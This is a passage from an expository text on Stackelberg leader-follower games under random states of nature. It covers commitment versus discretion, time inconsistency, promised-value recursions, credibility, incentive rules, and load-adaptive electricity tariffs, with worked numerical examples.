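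| Weather-contingent price | 5 | 4 / 6 | 9 / 11 | 51 | 25.5 |
| Discretion | 3.33 | 5.67 / 7.67 | 5.67 / 7.67 | 45.44 | 11.61 |

If the supplier keeps the freedom to set its price later instead of committing to the weather-contingent rule, it loses 5.56 and each customer loses 13.89. The supplier and its customers would therefore all be willing to pay for the supplier to commit.

Discretion would hurt the supplier more if it faced one large customer. The price $(\theta+k)/2$ rises by half a unit for every extra unit of equipment. A small customer ignores this because its own purchase does not move the average. A single large customer would take it into account and buy only 1.43 units of equipment, leaving the supplier with 33.65. Kydland and Prescott describe the case with small firms as an externality, because when policy depends on what firms have done, each firm's decision changes the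 policy that all the others face.

### The temptation to break the promise

Suppose that customers believe the weather-contingent rule and buy 5 units of equipment. In period 2, the supplier's most profitable prices are then 6.5 in cool weather and 8.5 in hot weather, rather than the rule's 4 and 6. At those prices it earns 42.25 in cool weather and 72.25 in hot weather, 6.25 more in each case than it would earn by following the rule. The customers' expected payoff falls from 25.5 to 3.63.

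The supplier promised low prices to persuade customers to buy equipment. By period 2 they have bought it, so the supplier no longer has that reason to keep prices low, even though its goals are the same as in period 1 and the rule already allowed for the weather. This is time inconsistency: a plan that was optimal when the leader announced it stops being optimal once the follower has acted on it.

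The marginal calculation makes the change visible. In a given kind of weather, a slightly higher price changes the supplier's profit at the rate $\theta+k-2p(\theta)$. Under discretion, the supplier raises the price until this is zero. A committed supplier has to count another effect, because customers who expect the higher price buy less equipment. Each unit of equipment raises sales by one unit in all weather, so it is worth the average price to the supplier. The condition becomes

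$$\theta+k-2p(\theta)-\mathbb{E}[p]=0,$$

which gives $p(\theta)=\theta/2$ when $k$ and the average price are both 5. Once customers have bought their equipment, the last term disappears.

Kydland and Prescott proved the same point for a general two-period problem. They call a policy consistent if, in every period, it is the best choice given past decisions and given that later choices will be made the same way. A policymaker who follows the consistent policy ignores how the second-period policy affects first-period decisions, so the policy is optimal only if that effect is zero or does not matter for the objective. They note that uncertainty changes the argument little, because one can replace each decision with a function of what people will be able to observe.

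One of their examples is a government that would prefer nobody built houses on a flood plain but, if the houses are there, would rather build dams and levees than let them flood. People know this, so they build on the plain, and the army engineers then build the levees. Announcing that there will be no levees doesn't help unless the announcement binds the government.

A supplier may break promises to its customers because their interests differ, but Kydland and Prescott's government gets a bad result even though it wants the best for its citizens. *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* (Stokey, 2003) explains that this happens only when private decisions depend on expected policy and also affect other people. Each household then ignores the benefit its decision brings to others, which gives the government a reason to mislead households for their own good, but rational households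 see through this.

### Commitment against flexibility

A fixed plan has an obvious drawback, which is that it cannot respond to the weather. In the equipment example, for any variance $\sigma^2$ small enough that customers buy some power in all weather, the supplier's expected profits are

$$\text{fixed price: }50,\qquad \text{discretion: }44.44+\frac{\sigma^2}{4},\qquad \text{weather-contingent price: }50+\frac{\sigma^2}{4}.$$

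Commitment is worth 5.56 to the supplier, and adapting the price to the weather is worth $\sigma^2/4$. With $\sigma^2=4$, adapting is worth only 1, so the supplier does better with the fixed price than with discretion. Discretion is better once $\sigma^2$ exceeds 22.2, for instance if $\theta$ swings between 5 and 15. It is never better than the weather-contingent rule, which has both advantages. A leader has to choose between commitment and flexibility only if it cannot make its promise depend on the weather.

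Even then, the supplier can compromise between a fixed price and full discretion. Suppose $\theta$ is 4 or 16, so that $\sigma^2$ is 36. The fixed price still earns 50, discretion earns 53.44 and the contingent rule would earn 59. If the supplier promises only that the price will never exceed 7.71, it earns 56.06. It charges 4.06 in cool weather. In hot weather it would like to charge about 10, but the cap holds it to 7.71. Although the cap is the same in all weather, it recovers almost half of what discretion loses relative to the contingent rule, because it binds in hot weather, when the supplier is most tempted to raise its price.

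Kydland and Prescott found that discretion can also do worse than never reacting. In their model of the investment tax credit, demand for an industry's output varies randomly. Policymakers estimate how firms invest and choose the best tax credit as though that behaviour were fixed. Firms then adapt to the new policy, and the policymakers revise their estimates and choose again. In most runs this process settled on the consistent policy. Whenever it did, Kydland and Prescott found a simple linear rule that performed better, usually by a wide margin.

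In one run, the first two rounds made the economy more stable, but performance fell after the third. The final policy was clearly worse than leaving the tax credit alone, by about as much as if the target variables had been 10 percent off on average. In another run, the process never settled, and the fluctuations grew with each round. These worked examples used plausible numbers rather than estimates for a real economy, so they show that such failures are possible, but not how common they are.

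### Why working backwards fails, and what repairs it

Backward induction would start by finding the supplier's best last-period price for every possible $k$ and $\theta$. That price is $(\theta+k)/2$, the same one the supplier charges under discretion, so using backward induction means assuming that the supplier breaks its promise.

Backward induction requires the rest of an optimal plan to be optimal from wherever the plan has led. This holds for the follower, who takes both the announced rule and the weather as given, but it fails for the committed leader, because $k$ and $\theta$ describe the equipment and the weather, not what the leader promised.

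The remedy is to add that record to the state. Let $v$ be the follower's promised value, the expected payoff from today onwards that the leader's earlier promises oblige it to deliver. Suppose that tomorrow's weather $w'$ has probability $\pi(w'\mid w)$ given today's weather $w$. After seeing $w$, the leader solves

$$J_t(x,w,v)=\max_{a,\,b,\,v'(\cdot)}\Big\{L_t(x,a,b,w)+\sum_{w'}\pi(w'\mid w)\,J_{t+1}\big(x',w',v'(w')\big)\Big\},\qquad x'=f_t(x,a,b,w),$$

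subject to two conditions. The first is that the leader keeps its promise:

$$F_t(x,a,b,w)+\sum_{w'}\pi(w'\mid w)\,v'(w')=v.$$

The other condition is that $b$ is a best response, so the follower wants to follow the plan. After the last period, the leader can promise only zero.

The leader can deliver $v$ partly through today's payoff and partly through promises for tomorrow, with a separate promise $v'(w')$ for each kind of weather. In period 1 the leader has made no promises yet, so it chooses the starting $v$ freely. After that it inherits $v$, just as it inherits the stock. A leader that reopens the plan in period 5 in effect chooses $v$ again, and it generally picks a different value from the one it promised.

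The form of the best-response condition depends on what the leader can react to. Under an incentive rule, a follower who deviates can lose the promised value, so the condition only needs to compare that value with the best payoff from deviating. Under a weather-contingent rule, the follower keeps the promised prices whatever it does. The leader then needs to know how much an extra unit of stock would be worth to the follower later, and may have to keep track of that marginal value alongside $v$ or instead of it.

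In the equipment example, the promised value is enough. A customer who will buy $q$ units has a second-period value of $v=q^2/2$, and an extra unit of equipment is worth $q$ to that customer, so $v$ and $q$ determine each other. In period 1 the supplier promises a value of 40.5 in cool weather and 60.5 in hot weather. These values correspond to purchases of 9 and 11 units, and their average of 10 is exactly enough to make customers buy 5 units of equipment. The supplier has nothing left to decide in period 2, since only prices of 4 and 6 deliver the promised values. If it could choose again in cool weather, it would cut $v$ from 40.5 to 21.1.

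Hernández and colleagues use the same idea in continuous time, for games in which the output moves at random. They treat the follower's future value as a quantity that the leader controls and that must equal the follower's actual final reward when the game ends. This turns the two-player game into a control problem for the leader alone, with a target to reach. They took the approach from the theory of contracts between a principal and an agent, where the promised value has long had this role.

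Another method keeps track of a weight instead of a promised value. *Recursive Contracts* (Marcet and Marimon, 2019) covers a general class of problems in which today's constraints involve future decisions, so the solutions do not satisfy the ordinary Bellman equation. It adds a variable that summarises past commitments, built from Lagrange multipliers, which measure how much the planner would gain if each constraint were loosened slightly. In the equipment example, the multiplier on the customers' purchase condition is 5. A supplier that keeps its word acts in period 2 as though each unit of power it sold brought in an extra 5, so it charges 4 or 6, depending on the weather, instead of the 6.5 or 8.5 it would charge without the weight. The weight is the same in both kinds of weather, so the supplier needs to remember only one number, whereas the first method required a promise for each.

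QuantEcon's online lecture *Stackelberg Plans* applies a related method to two firms that find it costly to change their output. The leader announces all its future output, and the follower's change in output today depends on the whole plan. The lecture adds the follower's current change in output to the state and treats it as given in every period except the first, when the leader chooses it. The model has no random weather, but the leader's output still depends on the past, not only on the two firms' current output.

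### Taxes that depend on public spending

*Optimal fiscal and monetary policy in an economy without capital* (Lucas and Stokey, 1983) contains the best-known model in economics of commitment under an exogenous state of nature. The state is government spending, which the government does not choose and which jumps in a war, for example. The government pays for it with a flat tax on labour and by borrowing. Households decide how much to work, consume and save. At the start, the government announces a tax rate for every possible history of spending, chosen to make households as well off as possible.

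The government's debt is also contingent. It sells securities that pay out next period only if spending takes a particular value, so it can arrange to owe less if a war breaks out. The prices households will pay for these securities depend on how much they expect to consume in each case, and hence on future taxes. Expected policy therefore affects today's decisions, much as the expected price of power affects customers' decisions to buy equipment.

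QuantEcon's *Optimal Taxation with State-Contingent Debt* sets out the recursion for a special case of the model. Let $s$ be the state that determines spending $g(s)$, $n$ the amount of labour and $n-g(s)$ consumption. Write $u_c$ and $u_\ell$ for the marginal utilities of consumption and leisure, and $\beta$ for the discount factor. The promise is $x=u_cb$, the debt $b$ measured by how much households value what it will buy. From the second period on, the government solves

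$$V(x,s)=\max_{n,\,x'(\cdot)}\Big\{u\big(n-g(s),1-n\big)+\beta\sum_{s'}\Pi(s'\mid s)\,V\big(x'(s'),s'\big)\Big\}$$

subject to

$$x=u_c\cdot\big(n-g(s)\big)-u_\ell\,n+\beta\sum_{s'}\Pi(s'\mid s)\,x'(s').$$

This has the same form as the recursion for the follower's promised value. The government must honour $x$ through today's budget surplus and new promises, one for each possible level of spending tomorrow.

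The first period differs from the others because the government inherits the debt $b_0$ but no promise about $u_c$, so it can reduce the burden of the debt by raising consumption, which lowers $u_c$. From the second period on, taxes vary only with current spending, and two wars of the same size bring the same tax rate whatever came before them. The initial debt affects the level of all these taxes because the government has to pay for it, but it enters the tax rule directly only in the first period. The plan is time inconsistent because a later government that reopened it would treat its own first period as special in the same way. If the government starts without debt, the first period follows the same tax rule as the others, but the plan is still time inconsistent when spending varies, because later governments inherit debts or assets whose value they would want to change. The temptation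 to reopen the plan disappears if the marginal utility of consumption is constant, because no government can then manipulate it.

### Whether anyone would believe the commitment

A leader who announces in advance how it will act under every weather outcome asks followers to believe that it will later act against its own interest, perhaps many times. Economists disagree about when followers should believe this.

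*Optimal Fiscal Policy without Commitment* (Debortoli, Nunes and Yared, 2020) describes Lucas and Stokey's solution to the tax problem. A government chooses the maturities of its debt so that later governments will want to carry out the original plan without outside enforcement. The paper shows that this does not always work, even in the same model and with the same definition of consistency. The original plan may call for a tax rate so high that a lower one would bring in more revenue, and no later government would choose such a rate, however the debt is arranged.

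Reputation works in more settings. Stokey notes that when the game repeats and the players are patient enough, the good outcome can survive without formal commitment. Suppose that the electricity supplier meets new customers every year, that the weather is independent from year to year, and that after one broken promise customers expect discretion for ever. Let $\delta$ be the value today of one unit of profit next year. Breaking the weather-contingent rule gains 6.25 now and costs 5.56 in every later year, so the supplier keeps the rule if

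$$6.25\le\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\times5.56,$$

that is, if $\delta$ is at least 0.53. A fixed price of 5 is harder to keep. In hot weather the supplier would gain 12.25 by breaking it, while the loss in later years is only 4.56, so $\delta$ has to be at least 0.73. The simpler promise is the less believable one here, because it asks the supplier to hold the price at 5 on a day when it would like to charge 8.5.

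This calculation assumes that customers can tell whether the supplier has broken its promise. Stokey discusses a model by Atkeson and Kehoe in which a central bank can either fix an exchange rate, which everyone sees, or set the growth of the money supply, which the public can only infer from inflation. A bank that can commit uses whichever instrument has the smaller random shocks. If it can't commit, it prefers the exchange rate even when that instrument's shocks are somewhat larger, because with money growth a random shock sometimes looks like a broken promise, and the bank loses the public's trust even though it kept its word.

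A contingent rule is worth having only if its trigger is public, such as the readings of an official weather station. Suppose the electricity supplier itself declares whether a day counts as hot, and customers cannot check. It would then charge 6 every day. Customers would foresee this and buy 4 units of equipment, and the supplier would earn 48, less than the 50 from a fixed price.

Kydland and Prescott recommend simple rules, partly so that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them. They suggest that legislatures might pass fiscal and monetary rules that take effect only after two years, with exceptions for emergencies. A rule passed two years ahead can still make prices depend on the weather, with one price for hot days and another for cool ones. But the delay prevents the leader from changing the rule after customers have bought their equipment, provided that they decide within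 the two years.

Stokey also argues for simple rules because some policymakers are short-sighted, greedy or incompetent, a problem largely separate from broken promises. In her model the government changes at random between a far-sighted type and a myopic one. People allow for the chance of a myopic government, so the far-sighted government has to distort its own policy to compensate. If the myopic type is likely enough, a simple rule is better, because it restrains the myopic government a lot and the far-sighted one only slightly.

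A leader can also pay a third party to enforce its commitment. Jiang, Wei and Xue (2024), in *Stackelberg Games with the Third Party*, start with a firm that announces its output before a competitor chooses. Once the competitor has committed, the leader can cut its output by a quarter and earn 12.5 percent more than by keeping its promise. To prevent this, an industry association, bank or government department takes a deposit from the leader and a fee from the followers. If the leader defects, this third party reduces the leader's payoff, by more the longer the defection lasts. Jiang and colleagues work out how large the reduction has to be to prevent defection.

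In the equipment example, a deposit slightly above 6.25 would make the weather-contingent rule credible in either kind of weather. The fixed price would need a deposit above 12.25 to be credible on a hot day. The third party has to be able to check both the weather and the price, and followers have to trust it more than they trust the leader.

On balance, the case against contingent commitment is strongest when the leader has private knowledge of the state or when nobody can punish the leader for breaking the commitment, as with a sovereign government. The case is weaker for a supplier that deals with the same public every year and ties its prices to a published temperature.

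### A leader that changes its mind about the follower

Some leaders abandon their plans because they have learned something about the follower. *When the Correct Model Fails* examines whether such a leader always benefits from having a correct model of how the follower will respond.

The state follows a linear equation without randomness, and each player tries to keep its own cost low. The leader does not know how the follower responds, though the follower's way of responding never changes. The leader starts with one belief about it and announces a plan, then receives a second belief at some later period and announces a new plan for the remaining time. The follower responds optimally to each plan as though it were final.

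In one of the numerical examples, the leader does better with a wrong belief about the follower than with the correct one. Both players want to bring a number down to zero over five periods, and the leader revises its plan after three. With the correct belief, the leader's total cost is 1,493.9. If it wrongly believes, both at the start and after the revision, that effort adds little to the follower's cost, its own total cost falls to 1,390.6. The leader then plans to do less itself, and its first push is about half as strong, so the follower pushes almost twice as hard.

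The mistaken leader's gain depends on revising its plan. It had announced that it would push the number away from zero in the last two periods, which gave the follower a reason to work harder early on. When those periods came, it pushed towards zero instead. The correctly informed leader did the same to a smaller extent. If both had been bound to their first announcements, the plan based on the truth would have had the lower cost by definition, since it minimises the leader's cost over the whole game. The mistaken leader gains in the same way as a supplier that announces prices of 4 and 6 and then charges 6.5 and 8.5. A follower that expected the revision would not have worked so hard.

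The paper proves that after the revision the correct belief is best if the state is the same as it would have been without the earlier mistake, a condition that rarely holds.

A wrong belief can also help the leader when it chooses one period at a time, even though that solution is time consistent. In a second example, the leader's cost is 347.2 with the correct belief and 299.4 with a wrong one. The wrong belief makes the leader almost passive, and the follower makes up for this with greater effort. An informed leader would like to be passive too, but without commitment it steps in each period, so the wrong belief partly substitutes for commitment.

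The paper then reports 1,000 simulated encounters in which the leader tries to follow a path without colliding with the follower, who may be following the leader, avoiding it or ignoring it. When the follower was ignoring the leader, the leader's cost was always lowest if its belief about the follower was correct. In the other two cases, a wrong belief sometimes led to a lower cost. This happened more often when leaders that announced a whole path revised it more frequently, but the timing of revisions made no difference for leaders that chose period by period.

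On average, however, wrong beliefs raised the leader's cost, and the correct belief came closest to the lowest cost. A leader that kept updating its estimate from the follower's behaviour also came close. Mistakes helped the leader only in exceptional cases, which it could not identify in advance, so it would still do better to learn what the follower wants.

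## Rules that react to what the follower has done

An incentive rule makes the leader's next action depend on what the follower has just done. If the leader chooses the rule well, a follower who cares only about its own payoff does what the leader wants.

When the leader's rule reacts to what the follower has done, the leader announces the rule first but acts second. Ho, Luh and Muralidharan (1981), in *Information Structure, Stackelberg Games, and Incentive Controllability*, call this a *reversed* Stackelberg problem. They point out that the leader is the player who announces its strategy first, regardless of who acts first.

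The crudest incentive rule is a threat to punish the follower severely unless it does exactly as told. Ho and colleagues note that a severe punishment may also hurt the leader, and then the follower may not believe the threat. A milder rule changes the leader's action in proportion to the follower's departure from the plan.

### How to build an incentive rule

Take the dam authority and the farmer again, but let both of them choose amounts. Both see whether the weather is wet or dry. The farmer then saves an amount of water $b$, and the authority releases an amount $a$. The farmer's payoff is

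$$F=3a-\tfrac12kb^2,$$

where $k$ is 1 in wet weather and 2 in dry weather, when saving is harder. The authority's payoff is

$$L=3b-\tfrac12b^2-\tfrac12(a-r)^2,$$

where $r$, the release that suits the dam best, is 4 in wet weather and 6 in dry weather.

The first step is to find the team optimum, which is what the authority would choose if the farmer obeyed. Here it is $b^*=3$ and $a^*=r$, which gives the authority 4.5 in either kind of weather.

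The second step is to draw a straight-line rule through that point:

$$a=a^*(w)+s(w)\big(b-b^*(w)\big).$$

A farmer who saves $b^*$ receives $a^*$, and each unit more or less changes the release by $s$.

The last step is to choose the slope $s$ so that the farmer wants to save $b^*$. The farmer now maximises $F\big(a^*+s(b-b^*),\,b,\,w\big)$, which depends on $b$ alone. Setting the derivative to zero at $b^*$ gives

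$$s\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial a}+\frac{\partial F}{\partial b}=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad s=-\frac{\partial F/\partial b}{\partial F/\partial a}.$$

The numerator, with its minus sign, is the farmer's loss from saving one more unit, and the denominator is the farmer's gain from one more unit of release. The slope therefore compensates the farmer exactly for the last unit saved. In the example it equals $3k/3=k$, so the authority announces a release of $b+1$ in wet weather and $2b$ in dry weather. The farmer's payoff is then $3(b+1)-\tfrac12b^2$ in wet weather and $6b-b^2$ in dry weather, and both peak at $b=3$.

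With a weather-contingent rule, the farmer would save nothing and the authority would earn 0 instead of 4.5. But the farmer would be better off, with 12 in wet weather and 18 in dry weather, compared with 7.5 and 9 under the incentive rule. The incentive rule rewards saving at the margin, but the farmer must save to get water that would otherwise be released without any saving. A farmer who could reject the incentive rule and still get the old releases would do so.

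The authority also loses less by enforcing the milder rule. If the farmer saves 2 in wet weather, the authority releases 3 instead of its preferred 4 and loses 0.5. A rule that released nothing unless the farmer saved exactly 3 would produce the same saving, but the authority would lose 8 if it carried out the threat. The straight-line rule also works fairly well when the authority is wrong about the farmer. If $k$ is really 1.5 in wet weather and the authority believes it is 1, the farmer saves 2 and the authority earns 3.5.

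### When such a rule exists

Basar (1984), in *Affine Incentive Schemes for Stochastic Systems with Dynamic Information*, proved that a straight-line rule of this kind exists under fairly mild conditions when both players see the same information about the state of nature. The leader may also have private information. The idea behind the proof is geometric. If the follower's payoff is strictly concave, the pairs of actions that the follower likes at least as much as the team optimum form a rounded region with the team optimum on its edge, and some straight line touches the region only at that point. The leader announces that line, and the follower, who can now pick only points on it, picks the team optimum.

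The rule is a straight-line function of the follower's action, but it can depend nonlinearly on the weather. It also need not be unique. Basar found at least two optimal rules in a numerical example. One reacts to the follower in the same way whatever the leader's private information is, while the other's reaction depends on that information.

The main condition is that the leader's action must matter to the follower. Ho and colleagues give an example in which the follower's payoff is

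$$-2b^2+(x_1+x_2)b+ha-b.$$

The random quantities $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and average zero. The leader sees both, while the follower sees only $x_2$. The team optimum is $b=x_2$ and $a=x_1+x_2$, and the slope formula, applied to the follower's expected payoff, gives

$$s=\frac{1+3x_2}{h}.$$

The slope has to vary with $x_2$, the part of the state of nature that both players see. The slope also grows as $h$ shrinks, because a leader whose action matters little to the follower has to react strongly to small departures. At $h=0$, no rule works.

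For games with several periods, researchers long thought such rules hard to find because the usual method of working backwards does not apply. Then Basar and Selbuz, Papavassilopoulos and Cruz, and Tolwinski independently solved linear-quadratic cases. Basar and Olsder describe Basar and Selbuz's approach, which starts from the team optimum and rewrites the leader's part of it as a rule with one period of memory. The leader compares the current state with the state that the previous period's plan should have produced. If they match, it follows the plan, and otherwise it adjusts its action. Ho and colleagues explain that this repeats the one-period construction, because the leader can usually work out what the follower did from two successive states and its own last action. The leader can punish a deviation for one period, two periods, or the rest of the game.

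Rokhlin and Ougolnitsky, in *Optimal Incentive Strategy in a Discounted Stochastic Stackelberg Game*, study a manager who pays several producers while a state such as the market price changes at random. A producer can always make nothing at no cost, so the manager cannot leave any of them with a loss overall. The manager first works out the best production plan as though it bore all the production costs itself, which is an ordinary one-player decision problem. It then promises to cover each producer's costs and adds a tiny bonus that is largest when the producer follows the plan. This brings the manager as close as it likes to the best possible value. Unlike the farmer, the producers are no worse off than if they had stayed out.

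### A tariff in two parts

Electricity prices suit this method because a bill can depend on what the customer has already used. Ho and colleagues begin with an example without weather. In it, the next unit of power is worth $10-q$ to a customer who already has $q$ units, generation costs $q^2/2$, the utility has capacity for 6 units, and the regulator allows a profit of 2 per unit sold. The utility wants to sell 6 units and collect 30, which covers a cost of 18 and a profit of 12. At a price of 4 per unit, the customer buys exactly 6 units, but this raises only 24, so the utility adds a fixed charge of 6 to make up the difference.

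*Load Adaptive Pricing* (Luh, Ho and Muralidharan, 1982) extends this to random weather. American utilities had to supply as much electricity as customers wanted at prices set in advance, and air conditioning and heating caused nearly all the peaks in demand. The paper compares three ways of pricing over a two-period cycle, such as day and night.

| Scheme | What the first price can depend on | What the second price can depend on |
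|---|---|---|
| Flat rate | What the utility knows at the start | The same, and it must equal the first price |
| Peak-load pricing | What the utility knows at the start | The same, but it may differ from the first price |
| Load-adaptive pricing | What the utility knows at the start | Also the first period's weather and consumption |

The first two schemes are fixed plans, and the third is an incentive rule. The utility announces in advance how it will calculate prices, then calculates each one at the start of its period. The customer sees the current price and the current weather before deciding how much to use.

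Let $q_{nm}$ be consumption in period $m$ of cycle $n$. If power were free, the customer would use $\xi_{nm}\bar q_m$, where $\bar q_m$ is a constant and $\xi_{nm}$ is a random factor with an average of 1 that captures the weather. Write $z_{nm}=q_{nm}-\xi_{nm}\bar q_m$ for the departure from this ideal, and $D_n=z_{n1}+z_{n2}$ for the total departure in a cycle. The customer's dissatisfaction in cycle $n$ is

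$$\tfrac12w_1z_{n1}^2+\tfrac12w_2z_{n2}^2+\tfrac12w_3D_n^2+\tfrac12w_4(D_{n-1}+D_n)^2.$$

The first two terms measure the discomfort of using too much or too little in each period. The third lets the customer make up for a cutback later in the same cycle, and the fourth in the next cycle. Generation costs $\tfrac12cq_{nm}^2$ in each period.

The customer minimises its dissatisfaction plus its bill. The utility in this model maximises the total surplus of both parties, so the bill cancels out of its objective. Its team optimum is the consumption that minimises dissatisfaction plus generation cost. Luh and colleagues find this consumption by working backwards, then show that a two-part tariff can make the customer choose it.

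### The tariff at work

The paper's numerical example has $w_1=w_2=1$, $w_3=\tfrac12$, $w_4=\tfrac14$ and $c=2$, and runs for an unlimited number of cycles. Apart from constants, the team optimum is

$$q_{n1}=0.465\,\xi_{n1}\bar q_1-0.051\,D_{n-1},\qquad q_{n2}=0.497\,\xi_{n2}\bar q_2-0.245\,z_{n1}-0.063\,D_{n-1}.$$

The unit prices that bring it about, again apart from constants, are

$$p_{n1}=-0.125\,D_{n-1},\qquad p_{n2}=-0.5\,z_{n1}-0.125\,D_{n-1}.$$

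The price goes up after the customer has used less than its ideal, because the utility expects the customer to catch up.

The fixed charge billed in the second period is

$$k_{n2}=\bar q_1(\xi_{n1}-1)\,q_{n1},$$

and the charge billed in the next cycle for the second period has the same form. The charge is fixed only in the sense that the customer can no longer change it when the bill arrives. While the first period lasts, each unit the customer uses adds $\bar q_1(\xi_{n1}-1)$ to the later bill. The utility has to set the price before it knows the period's weather, and this charge corrects the price afterwards.

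Suppose that $\bar q_1$ and $\bar q_2$ are both 10 and the weather has been average for a long time. Then the first period is hot enough to raise the customer's ideal consumption from 10 to 12.

| | Average weather, first / second period | Hot first period, first / second period |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal consumption | 10 / 10 | 12 / 10 |
| Units bought | 6.67 / 6.67 | 7.60 / 6.93 |
| Unit price | 18.33 / 15.00 | 18.33 / 15.54 |
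| Later charge per unit | 0 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
| Cost of generating one more unit | 13.33 / 13.33 | 15.19 / 13.86 |

The posted prices are above the cost of generation because using more now lowers later prices. In average weather, one more unit in the first period saves the customer 5 on later purchases, so its net cost to the customer is 18.33 − 5 = 13.33, which equals the cost of generating it.

A fixed price of 13.33 would lead to the same consumption in average weather as the load-adaptive tariff. But in the hot period the customer would buy 8.67 units instead of 7.60, because under a fixed price its consumption differs from its ideal by the same amount in any weather. The power stations must then meet all of the extra demand from the heat, whereas under the load-adaptive tariff they meet less than half of it.

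Luh and colleagues rank the utility's payoffs as follows:

$$\text{peak-load game}\le\text{peak-load team}<\text{load-adaptive team}=\text{load-adaptive game}.$$

The equality at the end is the main result. Under load-adaptive pricing, a selfish customer does as well for the utility as an obedient one. The strict inequality in the middle, between the two team values, can hold only if the customer knows less under peak-load pricing. Prices cancel out of the total surplus, so an obedient customer who saw the same weather and remembered the same past would produce the same surplus under both schemes. If the customer knows as much under peak-load pricing, the whole advantage of load-adaptive pricing comes from steering a selfish customer.

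A tariff may stay in force for years, so the paper also examines what happens over many cycles. As the number of cycles grows, the coefficients converge, and the customer faces the same formula every cycle. Disturbances also die out. In the example, a disturbance to one cycle's total consumption has an effect about a tenth as large in the next cycle, with the opposite sign, and about a hundredth as large in the one after.

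### What the tariff needs in order to work

The formulas contain $\xi$, so the utility must observe the weather and know how it changes how much the customer wants to use. Luh and colleagues consider this realistic because everyone can observe most of the relevant uncertainties. This assumption is less realistic for a factory whose demand depends on its own order book. If the utility had to ask the customer for $\xi$, the customer would have a reason to report a low value, because that would lower the later charge.

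The leader must generally know whatever the follower knew when it acted, or it cannot tell what the follower should have done. Control theorists call this arrangement *nested* information. Without it, the straight-line construction fails, and Ho and colleagues use a different kind of incentive. In their example, a firm's headquarters divides scarce resources between two divisions, each of which alone knows its own circumstances. Headquarters asks each division for a report and pays it a bonus based on the other division's payoff, as calculated from the other's report. Each division's total payoff then rises and falls with that of the whole firm, so neither gains by lying.

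The utility must also know the customer's preferences, here the weights $w_1$ to $w_4$, and it must keep to the announced formula. Keeping to the fixed charge is easy for a utility that maximises total surplus, since by the time it sends the bill the charge only moves money between the two parties. It is more tempted to recalculate the unit price, which still affects consumption.

The utility corrects each period's price through the next bill, but in a finite game no bill follows the final period. Luh and colleagues therefore add one more payment after play ends. A game with an unlimited number of cycles has no final period, so it doesn't need this payment.

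Finally, the model has a single customer, which could be a large factory or an organised group. If prices depended on the total consumption of a thousand unorganised households, each household's use would barely affect its future prices, and the incentive would almost disappear. The utility would need to meter each household and bill it according to its own past use. The paper leaves out the cost of the equipment but predicts that falling computer prices will make the scheme worthwhile.

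### Telling effort from luck

In the table above, a customer who buys 7.60 units in the first period is buying the amount the utility wants if the weather is hot, but too much if it is average. A utility that saw only the meter reading could not tell these two cases apart.

Hernández and colleagues quantify the value of this kind of knowledge in the game of shared effort and random output described earlier. In their benchmark, the costs and length of the game are as before, but the output starts at 1, the follower's effort can be at most 3, and the leader's can range from −10 to 10. Negative effort reduces the output.

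| What the leader's effort can depend on | Leader's value | Follower's value |
|---|---|---|
| The noise so far | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| The current output and the noise, with discretion | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| The current output and the noise, with commitment and a limited reaction | 3.73 | 1.48 |
| The whole path of the output, but not the noise | Between 3.73 and 4.5 | Between 0.5 and 1.48 |
| The whole paths of the output and the noise | 4.5 | 0.5 |

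In the first two rows the follower exerts an effort of 1, which is best for it when its actions don't affect the leader's behaviour. In the last row it exerts the maximum of 3, because a leader who sees both paths can work out the follower's effort and punish slacking. The leader announces that it will exert an effort of 1 as long as the follower exerts 3, and will cut its effort by at least 2 whenever the follower does anything else. This cut is large enough because slacking saves the follower at most 2 per unit of time. The follower complies, so the leader never has to carry out the threat and gets its team optimum.

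This power can hurt the follower. When Hernández and colleagues raised the follower's cost of effort by a quarter, the leader still demanded an effort of 3 and got 4.5, while the follower's value fell from 0.5 to −0.63. Under the other arrangements, the leader shared the loss.

The third row covers the *memoryless* case studied by Bensoussan and colleagues, in which the leader can use the current output but not its past path. For games in which the leader reacts to the state, they contrast the team approach, which looks for a rule that achieves the team optimum, with the maximum principle, a set of conditions that the best strategies must satisfy. In the memoryless case, the follower's response depends on how steeply the leader's effort rises with the output. The leader therefore chooses this slope as well as the level of its effort, and it can do as well with straight-line rules as with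 any others.

In the example, the leader starts from an effort of 1 and adds 1.67 times the difference between the actual output and the output the follower should have produced, given the noise. A steeper reaction could push the leader past its limits. The follower's effort raises the output, which makes the leader work harder and raises the output again. Early effort has the most time to build up in this way, so the follower works at the maximum for about the first third of the game and then eases off to an effort of 1 by the end. As in the tariff, the leader has the least influence over the last action.

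In the remaining case, the leader sees the output but not the noise, and so cannot tell whether a poor result came from low effort or bad luck. Any rule that rewards good results therefore also rewards luck.

In the method of Hernández and colleagues described earlier, such a leader tracks the value promised to the follower, which it can update from the output without knowing the follower's effort. At each moment, the leader chooses its own effort and how strongly the promised value reacts to the output. If the promised value rises by 3 for each extra unit of output, the follower finds it worthwhile to exert an effort of 3. The promised value must end equal to the final output, because the follower receives that amount before subtracting the cost of its effort.

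This last requirement burdens the leader because it does not see the noise. When the account reacts to output with a strength of 3, it also multiplies every random movement by 3, so it drifts away from output. The leader has to close the gap with its own effort, working harder after good luck and easing off or pushing output down after bad luck. The largest gap it can close shrinks as time runs out. If the gap reaches that limit, the leader must reduce the reaction to 1, and the follower's effort drops to 1 as well.

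A leader with a wider range of effort can tolerate a larger gap and keep the follower working at the maximum for longer. In the simulations, the leader's value rose when the limit on its effort went from 10 to 15, and Hernández and colleagues expect it to approach the team optimum as the limit grows. A weather station also helps, because the leader can subtract the noise that the weather explains before updating the account. Less luck then enters the account, and less effort goes into undoing it.

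## News that comes earlier, later or to one side only

A person who decides alone never loses by learning more. The statistician David Blackwell made this idea precise in the early 1950s. Suppose that anyone with one source of information could reproduce a second source by adding random errors to the first. Blackwell proved that every decision-maker does at least as well with the first source as with the second, whatever the payoffs and prior beliefs, because they could always add the errors and act as they would have with the second. Earlier news is likewise at least as good as later news, because someone who hears it in March can ignore it until July.

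The argument applies to a follower whose news does not change what the leader does, but not to the leader. A leader can ignore a forecast but cannot make the follower ignore it, and the leader's problem changes when the follower responds differently. In the one-period tariff example, the supplier lost 2 when its customer learned the weather before ordering.

Without commitment, a leader can earn less when it has more information. In the equipment example, the supplier without commitment earned 33.65 from one large customer, who held back on equipment because the supplier would see it and raise the price. If the supplier could not see the equipment, the customer would take the price as given and buy as much as small customers do, and the supplier would earn 45.44. A leader who can commit avoids this loss by announcing a rule that does not use the information.

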